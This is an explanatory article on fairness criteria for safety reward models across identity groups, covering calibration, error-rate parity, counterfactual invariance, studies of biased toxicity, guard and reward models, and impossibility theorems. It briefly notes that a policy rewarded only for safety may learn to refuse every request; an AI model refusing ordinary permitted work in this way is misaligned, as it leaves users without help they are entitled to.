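# Which fairness criterion a safety reward model should satisfy across identity groups

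## What a safety reward model is and what fairness criteria ask of it

A safety reward model is a learned model that scores how harmful a text is, usually a language model's response to a prompt. Developers use the score as a penalty when they train another language model, called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses with high harm scores less likely. Training produces too many responses for people to score themselves. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, the policy wrote 512 responses at each step, and the last stage alone took 1,700 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

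The policy learns from the scorer's mistakes as readily as from its correct scores. One frequent mistake is giving a high harm score to harmless text that mentions gay people, Muslims or another group, or that is written in a minority dialect. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, who have mostly worked on scores such as credit scores and the risk scores courts use for defendants, have several precise definitions of how a score can treat groups alike. These definitions conflict, so a developer has to choose.

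### From human judgments to a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training starts with people reading and judging responses. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers first labelled each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk under any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked two answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can disagree. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a refusal is the more harmless answer and a thorough, well-organized reply is the more helpful one. Meta also separated the two, training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety (*Llama 2*, 2023).

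A scorer that learns from labels estimates the probability that a response is harmful. DeepSeek built its safety reward model this way, from 106,000 prompts with model-written responses that carried the label "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. Other developers take the estimate from a guard model, a classifier that companies use to screen what goes into and comes out of a chatbot. A guard model answers with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and it assigns a probability to each word before it answers. *ThinkSafe* (2026) computes its safety reward from those two probabilities:

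reward = p(safe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

If the guard model assigns 0.6 to "safe" and 0.2 to "unsafe", the reward is 0.75 and the implied probability of harm is 0.25.

A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a good probability, though. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration error of several scorers, which is roughly the average gap between the predicted probability of an outcome and how often it occurs. On BeaverTails, a public collection of labelled questions and answers, the guard model LlamaGuard-3-8B had an error of 0.119. Their own reward model, which learned from both labels and comparisons, had an error of 0.017, but it had trained on BeaverTails. On CoSApien, a benchmark outside their model's training data, its error was 0.076 and LlamaGuard's was 0.169. Each of these figures pools all the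 texts in a test set, so a scorer can have a low pooled error and still give scores that are too high for one group and too low for another.

Preference models learn from comparisons instead. The standard assumption is that each response has a hidden score, and that the larger the gap between two scores, the more reliably people prefer the better response. This is the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in the form that language model developers use:

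P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A score gap of 0 gives a predicted probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)). *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes such a safety reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on pairs of responses that experts had annotated for safety violations.

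The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so the comparisons cannot determine what the raw score should be. For this reason, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the raw score is not an absolute measure of anything. Using it as a probability, for instance to block unsafe replies, requires a further calibration step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

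Suppose a safety reward model's raw harm scores run two points higher for replies to prompts about Muslims than for replies to prompts about Christians. The comparisons used to train the model cannot show whether that gap is right, because no rater compared replies to different prompts.

Calibration still makes sense for the predicted choices. Among pairs where the model gives the first response a 70% chance of winning, raters should prefer that response about 70% of the time. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) extended this idea from pairs to longer rankings. They found that reward models' calibration correlated strongly, though not perfectly, with their accuracy on a benchmark. But even a model that is well calibrated in this sense can have raw scores that mean nothing on their own.

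Some safety scorers are trained on both comparisons and labels. Dai and colleagues trained their harm scorer, which they call a cost model, this way. They imagine a response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and give it a score of zero. The label "harmful" then counts as a comparison in which the real response was more harmful than the imaginary one, and the label "harmless" as a comparison in which it was less harmful. This fixes the zero point, so σ of the cost estimates the probability of harm. Only a test against labels can show whether that estimate is accurate.

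### From the score to the policy

Once the reward model exists, developers train the policy to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy is π, and E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over prompts x from a training set and the policy's responses y. Training starts from the reference model, π_ref, and keeps the policy close to it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely write. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

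Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing a policy that moves away from the reference model. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy may collapse to a handful of high-scoring answers. The penalty can be weak. In the first stage of training, DeepSeek set its weight, β, to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

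Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. So the two-point gap between prompts about Muslims and prompts about Christians would not change the policy by itself. The policy depends on reward gaps between responses to the same prompt, for example between a reply that names a group and one that avoids naming it.

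Harm is usually only one part of r. Dai and colleagues subtract it: the reward is the helpfulness score minus λ times the harm score, and the weight λ rises during training for as long as the policy's average harm is above a set limit. OpenAI multiplies. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) the reward is h × s, where h is helpfulness and s runs from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. A harmless response that wrongly gets s = 0 therefore earns nothing, however helpful it is. (With a product, a constant added to the safety score does matter, because it changes how much helpfulness counts.)

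A policy rewarded only for safety may learn to refuse every request. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives this as the reason for a combined reward that also favours helpfulness and few refusals. DeepSeek sorted its general prompts into a safety set and a helpfulness set and used only the matching reward model on each. So when the safety model treats a harmless text as harmful (a false positive), no helpfulness score offsets the error.

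### Whose identity

An identity group is a set of people who share a trait such as religion, race, gender or sexual orientation. A group can be involved in the scoring of a text in four ways, which are easy to confuse.

A text may mention an identity group, or it may be written in the group's dialect, such as African American English, without mentioning any group. To study mentions, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, had crowdworkers mark the identities mentioned in online comments, then compared a classifier's scores across the marked sets.

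The person asking may also belong to the group. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes fairness towards the user from fairness towards third parties, such as job candidates whom a model evaluates. It focuses on the user, arguing that people use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's, and studies the user's first name as a clue to identity.

Finally, the people who rated the training data may belong to the group. In that case, the scorer may have learned to favor one group's idea of harm over another's.

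All four groups can differ in a single exchange. For example, a Jewish student asks about Ramadan, the chatbot's reply mentions Muslims and is in standard English, and the scorer that judges the reply was trained on ratings from mostly Christian raters. The discussion below mainly covers text that mentions a group and text in a group's dialect. Both are features of the scorer's input, so they can directly affect its score. The scorer often has no information about who asked, and the raters' identity is a fact about its training data.

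### The five criteria

All the definitions use the same hypothetical case, which has 1,000 responses that mention group A, 300 of them harmful, and 1,000 that mention group B, 100 of them harmful. A group's base rate is the share of responses mentioning it that are harmful, here 30% for A and 10% for B. We assume for now that "harmful" is a fact about each response and has been recorded correctly. S is the score, from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harm. Y is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and G is the group that the response mentions.

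Calibration within groups means that a score of 20% amounts to a 20% chance of harm whichever group the text mentions, and likewise for every other score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every s

For example, among responses that score 0.2, about 20% of those that mention group A are harmful, as are about 20% of those that mention group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) defined this condition for risk scores in general in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They explain that the condition is appealing because if the same score means different things in different groups, whoever uses the score has a reason to treat the groups differently.

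Error-rate parity starts from the truth about each text and asks how often the scorer gets it wrong. Choose a threshold c, and flag every text that scores c or more. Then require

P(S ≥ c | Y = 0, G = A) = P(S ≥ c | Y = 0, G = B)

P(S < c | Y = 1, G = A) = P(S < c | Y = 1, G = B)

The first line equalizes false positive rates, and the second equalizes false negative rates, the shares of harmful texts that the scorer misses. For example, if the scorer flags 5% of the harmless responses that mention group A, it must also flag 5% of the harmless responses that mention group B, and it must miss equal shares of the harmful ones. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced this criterion as equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Their stricter version for scores requires the score to be statistically independent of the group among texts with the same true label, which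 makes error rates equal across groups at every threshold. They also defined a weaker version that covers only people with the favourable true outcome, such as borrowers who repay. For a harm scorer, the favourable outcome is being harmless, so the weaker version reduces to equal false positive rates.

The policy, however, trains on the score itself, and often no threshold comes into it. Balance for harmless texts is the form of error-rate parity that does without one:

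E[S | Y = 0, G = A] = E[S | Y = 0, G = B]

Kleinberg and colleagues define balance for the negative class, which here means that harmless responses have the same average score whichever group they mention. For example, harmless responses that mention group A and those that mention group B might both average 0.08. Balance for the positive class is the same condition applied to harmful responses. Equal averages are a weaker requirement than equal error rates at every threshold. Suppose every harmless response about one group scores 0.2, while half of those about another group score 0 and half score 0.4. The averages match, but at a threshold of 0.3 the false positive rates are 0% and 50%.

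Counterfactual invariance compares texts where the other criteria compare groups. Take a counterfactual pair, two texts t and t′ that differ only in the identity they name, and require

S(t) = S(t′), for every such pair

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example. Its baseline toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance, whereas an invariant scorer would give both the same number. The paper's formal definition allows the two scores to differ by a small tolerance ε. Garg and colleagues note that they change words in a text and make no claim about changing anyone's actual identity, an idea that many social scientists doubt is coherent. The swap is harder for a dialect, because it means rewriting the whole text while keeping its meaning.

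Demographic parity drops the question of what is harmful altogether and equalizes the average score:

E[S | G = A] = E[S | G = B]

In the example, parity of averages would give the 1,000 responses that mention group A and the 1,000 that mention group B the same average harm score, even though three times as many of the group A responses are harmful. Hardt and colleagues object that this criterion allows careful decisions in one group and careless ones in the other, as long as the totals match, and that it rules out even a scorer that is right about every text when base rates differ. It is useful here mainly as a contrast, since people easily mistake the other criteria for it.

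None of the five criteria measures accuracy, so accuracy has to be required separately. A scorer that gives every text the same number satisfies error-rate parity, balance for harmless texts, counterfactual invariance and demographic parity. It fails calibration within groups when base rates differ, but a scorer that gives each text its group's base rate satisfies calibration, even though it gives threats and greetings within a group the same score.

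The criteria also require different evidence. To check calibration or error rates, an auditor needs correct harm labels for texts about each group. To check demographic parity, the auditor needs only the scores and which group each text is about. Checking counterfactual invariance requires no harm labels, but the auditor must be able to edit a text and score it again, and someone must decide which edits should not change the score.

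The names of these criteria are less settled than their formulas. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define counterfactual invariance for reward models much as above. Counterfactual pairs are hard to obtain, however, and their training method does not use them. It penalizes differences in score distributions across values of the irrelevant factor, which is closer to demographic parity. They acknowledge that this is only a necessary condition for the invariance they want. A variant applies the penalty separately to the responses that raters preferred and those they rejected, which is closer to error-rate parity.

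*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) uses "counterfactual fairness" in yet another sense, to mean parity between groups among people who are alike in some permitted respect, such as age. This definition does not involve swapping words. The paper's definitions also concern a preference model's predicted choices. Its version of demographic parity requires the model to give the response that raters preferred the same average probability of winning in every group. A reward model could meet that standard exactly even if its raw harm scores were higher for every text about one of the groups.

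## Evidence that harm scores are higher for some identity groups

The first studies measured toxicity classifiers, which score online comments. Later studies cover guard models, language models prompted to detect hate speech, and reward models. Studies without harm labels can show only that scores differ between groups, and some of that gap may reflect real differences in how harmful the texts are.

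### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built an early toxicity classifier that gave an unreasonably high score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data. The classifier had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Some identity terms appeared far more often in the toxic comments than in the comments overall:

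| Identity term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% |

In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that rate also held in the training data, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% / 0.5%), compared with about 12% of those containing "white". The training data had few harmless uses of "gay", and the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

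To remedy this, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected terms, taken from Wikipedia articles. For each term, they added enough to bring its share of toxic texts down to the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long texts because short comments are more often toxic.

They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences made from templates with a slot for an identity term, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" or "I hate all [term]". The template determines whether the sentence is toxic, so a harmless sentence that scores above the threshold is a false positive. To measure error-rate parity, Dixon and colleagues added up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total fell from 74.1 to 52.9, which left more than two thirds of the variation in place. In a control version with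 4,620 randomly chosen passages, the total was 77.7, so the improvement did not come from extra data alone. The corresponding total for missed toxic sentences fell from 36.7 to 30.7, and the classifier ranked ordinary comments about as well as before.

Since every term went into the same templates, the differences between terms are also failures of counterfactual invariance.

To avoid choosing a threshold, Borkan and colleagues, from the same team, measured how a scorer orders pairs of comments. Their starting point is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect scorer has an AUC of 1, and a scorer that guesses has 0.5. For each identity group they calculated three versions, in which "background" means comments that do not mention the group:

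- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. A low value means that the scorer cannot tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments from the background. A low value means false positives for the group at many thresholds.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments from the background. A low value means missed attacks on the group.

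The last two are threshold-free relatives of error-rate parity. None of the three tests calibration, because they use only the order of the scores.

Borkan and colleagues compared two versions of Perspective, a public service that scores comments for toxicity. Developers had added harmless training examples to the later version, TOXICITY@6, to reduce the bias. On the artificial sentences, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" rose from 0.43 in TOXICITY@1 to 0.91 in TOXICITY@6. For "gay" it rose from 0.57 to 0.84, and for "lesbian" from 0.67 to 0.98. At 0.43, a harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. The old version's Subgroup AUC for the same word was 0.98, so it separated toxic from harmless sentences containing the word well, but it scored both kinds too high.

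Much of that upward shift remained in TOXICITY@6. Another of their measures compares harmless sentences that contain an identity term with other harmless sentences, which makes it a version of balance for harmless texts that uses ranks instead of averages. Harmless sentences containing "gay" outscored other harmless sentences about 98% of the time in TOXICITY@1 and about 97% of the time in TOXICITY@6. TOXICITY@6 was much better for a website that removes comments above a threshold. A policy trained on the score would still be penalized consistently more for using the word, although this measure does not show how large the penalty is.

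TOXICITY@6 improved less on the earlier version with real comments than with artificial ones. Borkan and colleagues used 1.8 million real comments with toxicity labels, 450,000 of which were also labeled for the identities they mention. Raters judged 28.4% of the comments mentioning gay or lesbian people toxic, against 15.0% of those mentioning men and 8.0% of all comments. On comments of under 100 characters, TOXICITY@6 did better than the earlier version for most groups, but not for comments mentioning Black or Asian people, for whom the developers had added no harmless examples. On comments of all lengths, the two versions differed little. The labels come from crowd workers, who also make errors, so some comments counted as false positives may in fact be toxic.

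### False alarms and missed attacks in current language models

Many companies now give a general language model a written policy and ask it to classify posts. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, tested this method on 500 posts from HateXplain, a collection of Twitter and Gab posts classed as hate speech, offensive or normal. They counted how often a model labelled a post as hate speech when the human annotators had not. These false positives are one of the two kinds of error that error-rate parity covers.

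Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, made this mistake on 9 of 11 posts that mentioned Jews, 14 of 23 on Africans, 11 of 19 on Islam and 9 of 29 on gay people. Its lowest rate was for posts that mentioned women, at 4 of 29. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had higher rates than Gemini for seven of the eight groups, and its lowest rate was also for women.

The groups are small, and "not hate speech" includes posts that the annotators considered offensive, so some of these errors are misclassified insults rather than harmless remarks. But a gap between 14 of 23 and 4 of 29 is too large to put down to chance alone. Badhe and Tiwari then used another model to write ten extra rules from 480 labelled posts, with exceptions that the classifier had to check first. Gemini's overall rate fell from 40.9% to 16.8%, but the rates remained unequal across groups. The rate for women fell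 to zero, while the rate for Jews was still 7 of 11. On a second dataset, where the original policy had mostly missed implied hate, rules written in the same way raised the number of false hate labels from 2 to 5 out of 27 posts.

Posts about different groups also differ in wording, which could produce such gaps by itself. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, removed this difference. From HateCheck, a published test suite for hate speech detection, they selected 421 templates that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. For each template, they subtracted the average error for the other six groups from each group's error. Because each template has the same label for every group, the result bears on both error-rate parity and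 counterfactual invariance.

All four language models in the test had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful text) above 95%. On the whole test suite, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 statements about Black people that it wrongly flagged contained reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups. On the templates that were identical across groups, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8).

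Wang and Song therefore attribute most of the false positive gaps to the composition of the test suite. They are right about identity terms, but flagging a reclaimed slur used in a friendly way is still a false positive, and it harms the people who use these words that way. A test that swaps identity terms misses this error because the sentence has no natural counterpart for another group.

Missed attacks did not disappear on identical templates. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. GLM-5.3-Flash had a gap of 1.6 points, and the fourth model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, had no clear gap. Hy4 Preview, for example, classed "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal dislike and the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. In 22 of the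 30 templates where it missed an attack on women, its explanation followed this pattern. (A model's stated reason need not be what caused its answer.)

Wang and Song tried to close the gap by adding to the prompt HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps for women changed to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4 Preview missed 13 more attacks on immigrants with the definition than without it.

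Badhe and Tiwari's models also produced the fewest false hate labels for posts about women. The two studies used different models and texts, but both results would fit a scorer that needs stronger evidence to treat a text about women as hateful. Unequal scoring can therefore make a group's scores too low as well as too high.

### Guard models and training-data filters

An audit from June 2026 covers guard models of the kind that can supply a safety reward. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three of them, along with four filters that developers use to remove unwanted text before training a language model. The texts were sentences from web pages that mention a gender or a region of origin. All three guard models flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people, and sentences about women more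 often than sentences about men:

| Guard model | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge-v0.1 | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The largest gap was for a region. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mention Central Americans, against 26.2% for other regions.

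These are flag rates, which correspond most closely to demographic parity. They do not show how many of the flagged sentences were harmless. The sample is also limited to sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. One filter flags any sentence that contains a word from a list of sexual words. It flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people, 48.5% of those about cisgender people, and 99.3% of those about Central Americans. So the guard models may have been reacting to sexual vocabulary that was more common in the sentences about some groups. The verdicts of MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard did agree moderately well with this word list. But such lists also flag innocent uses of identity terms, so the vocabulary does not show that the flags were correct.

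Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove sentences from a training corpus. In a sample of 500 sentences, the students would have kept 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. This suggests that many flags were unnecessary, but it is not a false positive rate, because the researchers deliberately favoured sentences that the systems classified differently, and because a person may want to keep a harmful sentence in a corpus, for example as first-person testimony. The figure also pools all groups, so it cannot show whether unnecessary flags affect transgender people more often than cisgender people.

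### Reward models

Most studies of reward models are about general preference models, where a high score means a good response, so a lower score for a group corresponds to a higher harm score.

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested counterfactual invariance directly in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They put different sentences, such as "I am a woman" and "I am a man", in front of two copies of the same response and recorded which copy the reward model preferred. An invariant model would choose each copy about half the time. A model trained on legal advice from Reddit chose the "woman" copy over the "man" copy in about 90% of cases, and "I am black" over "I am white" in about 79%.

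A win rate shows which text a model prefers but not how strongly, since even a tiny score gap can decide every comparison between otherwise identical texts. So Kumar and colleagues also put the sentences in front of answers that differed in quality. When the better answer began with "I am a man" and the worse one with "I am a woman", the prefixes reversed some correct rankings, and the model's accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points from a baseline of 79%.

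The direction of the bias depended on the training data. On four Reddit datasets, reward models generally scored the "black" prefix higher than the "white" one. On a dataset of chatbot responses from the AI company Anthropic, the order was reversed, though the results were noisier. The "woman" prefix scored at least as high as the "man" prefix on both the Reddit and Anthropic data. The underlying language models had varied preferences before preference training but became similar after training on the same data, so Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the datasets. The effect was much weaker on the part of Anthropic's dataset where raters judged harmlessness, which most resembles the training data of a safety reward model. These results are all score differences, and "I am a woman" is an unusual way for a chatbot to open a response.

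The broadest study of dialect, *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The researchers used a set of rules to translate the prompts and responses from mainstream American English into African American Language (also called African American English). On the translated text, the models picked the better response less often, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. A model preferred the refusal in mainstream English, but the response that gave out a PIN in the translated version. The accuracy drop is an inequality in error rates, although the errors are wrong rankings, not harmless texts scored as harmful.

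Mire and colleagues also tested counterfactual invariance for dialect by comparing the scores of the two versions directly. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, with gaps from 0.44 to 1.03 in Cohen's d (the average gap divided by its spread, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large). Even when the prompt was in African American Language, every model scored mainstream responses higher.

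But this result depends on the translations. Speakers of the dialect rated one of the two translation methods 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for sounding natural, and a reward model might give a lower score to any text that sounds unnatural. Mire and colleagues repeated the score comparison on 2,365 pairs written or transcribed by people. Six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. However, most of these pairs are tweets with no prompt, and reward models normally score a response to a prompt. Neither dataset therefore establishes whether reward models score natural responses in the dialect higher or lower than mainstream ones.

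*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) also found that the direction of the gap varied. Ten reward models were given the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English, each time with the same correct answer. Eight models had a significant gap. Averaged over the models, algorithm problems scored higher in standard English (by 0.43), while logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in African American English (by 0.08 and 0.14). The gap for mathematics was not significant. In one family of reward models, standard English scored higher by an average of 0.41 in the base version, but African American English scored higher by 0.19 after instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests. All the task effects were small (Cohen's d of at most 0.25).

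In a further test on single words instead of whole problems, words found only in the dialect texts scored higher than words found only in the standard ones, so a gap in full texts is not simply the sum of penalties on particular words. Elle's test, like Mire and colleagues' score comparison, shows a failure of counterfactual invariance but does not demonstrate false positives. Elle's test also varies only the dialect of the prompt, and a gap that is the same for every response to a prompt does not change the best policy.

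*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), an earlier paper by the same author, tested seven publicly available reward models for stereotypes. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim flee from a bombing, and the model scores three answers to who planted the bomb: the Muslim, the Christian, or that nobody can tell. The models all did well on a standard benchmark but showed social biases on such questions, though different models favoured different stereotypes. The test has correct answers, so it can expose real errors, but these are errors in choosing the best answer, not in judging how harmful a text is.

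The evidence is strongest for the older toxicity classifiers. Their false positives on words such as "gay" and "homosexual" occurred in sentences whose labels were certain, had a visible cause in the training data, and became less frequent when developers corrected it. For current reward models, many studies find that identity or dialect changes the score, but the direction varies with the dataset, task and training stage, and the size ranges from negligible to large. None of the four reward model studies measured how often a safety reward model gives a high harm score to harmless text about each group, which a developer would need to know to check error-rate parity.

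## Why calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold

In 2016, critics and defenders of COMPAS, software that US courts use to score criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, judged it by different definitions of fairness. The news organization ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating, which is a failure of error-rate parity. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both groups, and other researchers showed that the score was calibrated. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked these claims on the same data and found them all at least approximately true.

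The same conflict affects harm scores. It arises whenever the base rates of two groups differ and the scorer makes mistakes.

### The theorem and its proof

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can be calibrated within groups and balanced for both harmless and harmful texts only if the groups have equal base rates or the score is always right. The running example can illustrate the proof. It has 1,000 responses that mention group A (A texts), 300 of them harmful, and 1,000 that mention group B (B texts), 100 of them harmful.

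Suppose 100 of the A texts score 0.2. If the scores are calibrated, 20 of those texts are harmful, which equals the sum of their scores. The same is true at every other score, so each group's scores add up to its number of harmful texts, 300 for A and 100 for B. Each group's average score therefore equals its base rate.

Write p for a group's base rate, x for the average score of its harmless texts and y for the average score of its harmful texts. Then

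(1 − p)x + py = p, and so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The two balance conditions require both groups to have the same average score for harmless texts, x, and the same average score for harmful texts, y. Calibration requires x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p) in each group, where p is the share of texts that are harmful. The odds of harm, p/(1 − p), are 3/7 for group A and 1/9 for group B, so both groups can have the same x and y only if y = 1 and x = 0. Because scores range from 0 to 1, every harmful text must then score exactly 1 and every harmless text exactly 0.

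Suppose the scorer is good but imperfect, and harmful texts average 0.7 in both groups. Calibration requires each group's scores to add up to its number of harmful texts, which is 300 for group A and 100 for group B. The 300 harmful A texts account for 210 of A's 300 points, leaving 90 points for the 700 harmless A texts, an average of 0.129. The 100 harmful B texts account for 70 of B's 100 points, leaving 30 points for the 900 harmless B texts, an average of 0.033. On average, harmless mentions of group A are penalized 3.9 times as much as harmless mentions of group B, although the scorer is perfectly calibrated for both.

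A developer can close this gap by giving up calibration. Suppose that harmless texts average 0.1 and harmful texts 0.7 in both groups. The scores then understate the harm in A texts, which average 0.28 against a base rate of 0.30, and overstate it in B texts, which average 0.16 against a base rate of 0.10. Demographic parity conflicts with calibration even more directly, because it requires equal group averages and calibration fixes them at 0.30 and 0.10.

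The theorem holds for any method of scoring, by people or by software, whether or not the scorer can see which group a text mentions. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem* that it also holds without full calibration, as long as the average score is too high or too low by the same amount in both groups, compared with each group's base rate. So a developer cannot avoid the conflict by making the scorer equally harsh on both groups.

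The conflict also remains when the score is put on another scale. Matsui Smola and Smola consider scores that are not probabilities, but where a given score corresponds to the same share of harmful texts in both groups. If such a score also has equal error rates at every threshold, it must separate harmful from harmless texts perfectly.

### The same conflict for flags

Chouldechova's theorem is about yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to flag a text. In place of calibration it uses predictive parity, which requires the same share of flagged texts to be harmful in every group. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). With FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, every scorer satisfies

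FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the positive predictive value is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.2 for both groups. The scorer catches 240 of the 300 harmful group A texts. Since 80% of its flags are correct, it also flags 60 of the 700 harmless ones, or 8.6%. It catches 80 of the 100 harmful group B texts and flags 20 of the 900 harmless ones, or 2.2%. The false positive rate is again 3.9 times as high for group A, because the odds of harm are 3.9 times as high.

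In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If both groups had the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, this difference in base rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants, which widened the gap.

Predictive parity at one threshold is not the same as calibration, as Chouldechova points out. A calibrated score can have a different PPV for each group, because one group's flagged texts may lie further above the threshold. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, make use of this. They look for calibrated scores that produce equal error rates once someone applies a threshold to them. In the running example, these scores would do it, with a threshold of 0.5:

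| | Flagged texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | score 0.87 (240 harmful, 35 harmless) | score 0.08 (60 harmful, 665 harmless) |
| Group B | score 0.64 (80 harmful, 45 harmless) | score 0.02 (20 harmful, 855 harmless) |

Each score equals the share of harmful texts among those that receive it, so the scorer is calibrated. It also flags 5% of harmless texts and misses 20% of harmful texts in both groups. This could work well for a filter that blocks flagged texts. But training a policy on the score itself would still treat the groups differently, because harmless texts average 0.122 in group A and 0.054 in group B.

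### Calibration with one error-rate condition

In the example with y = 0.7, the scorer was calibrated and balanced for harmful texts but not for harmless ones. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) proved in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated score can satisfy one error-rate condition, such as balance for harmless texts or a weighted sum of both kinds of error that is equal across groups, but can satisfy two different conditions only if its predictions are perfect.

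Pleiss and colleagues assume that the developer has the best calibrated scorer available for each group. The developer can then equalize errors only by making the scorer worse for the group on which it does better. Their method picks some of that group's texts at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because the share of harmful texts in a random sample equals, on average, the group's base rate.

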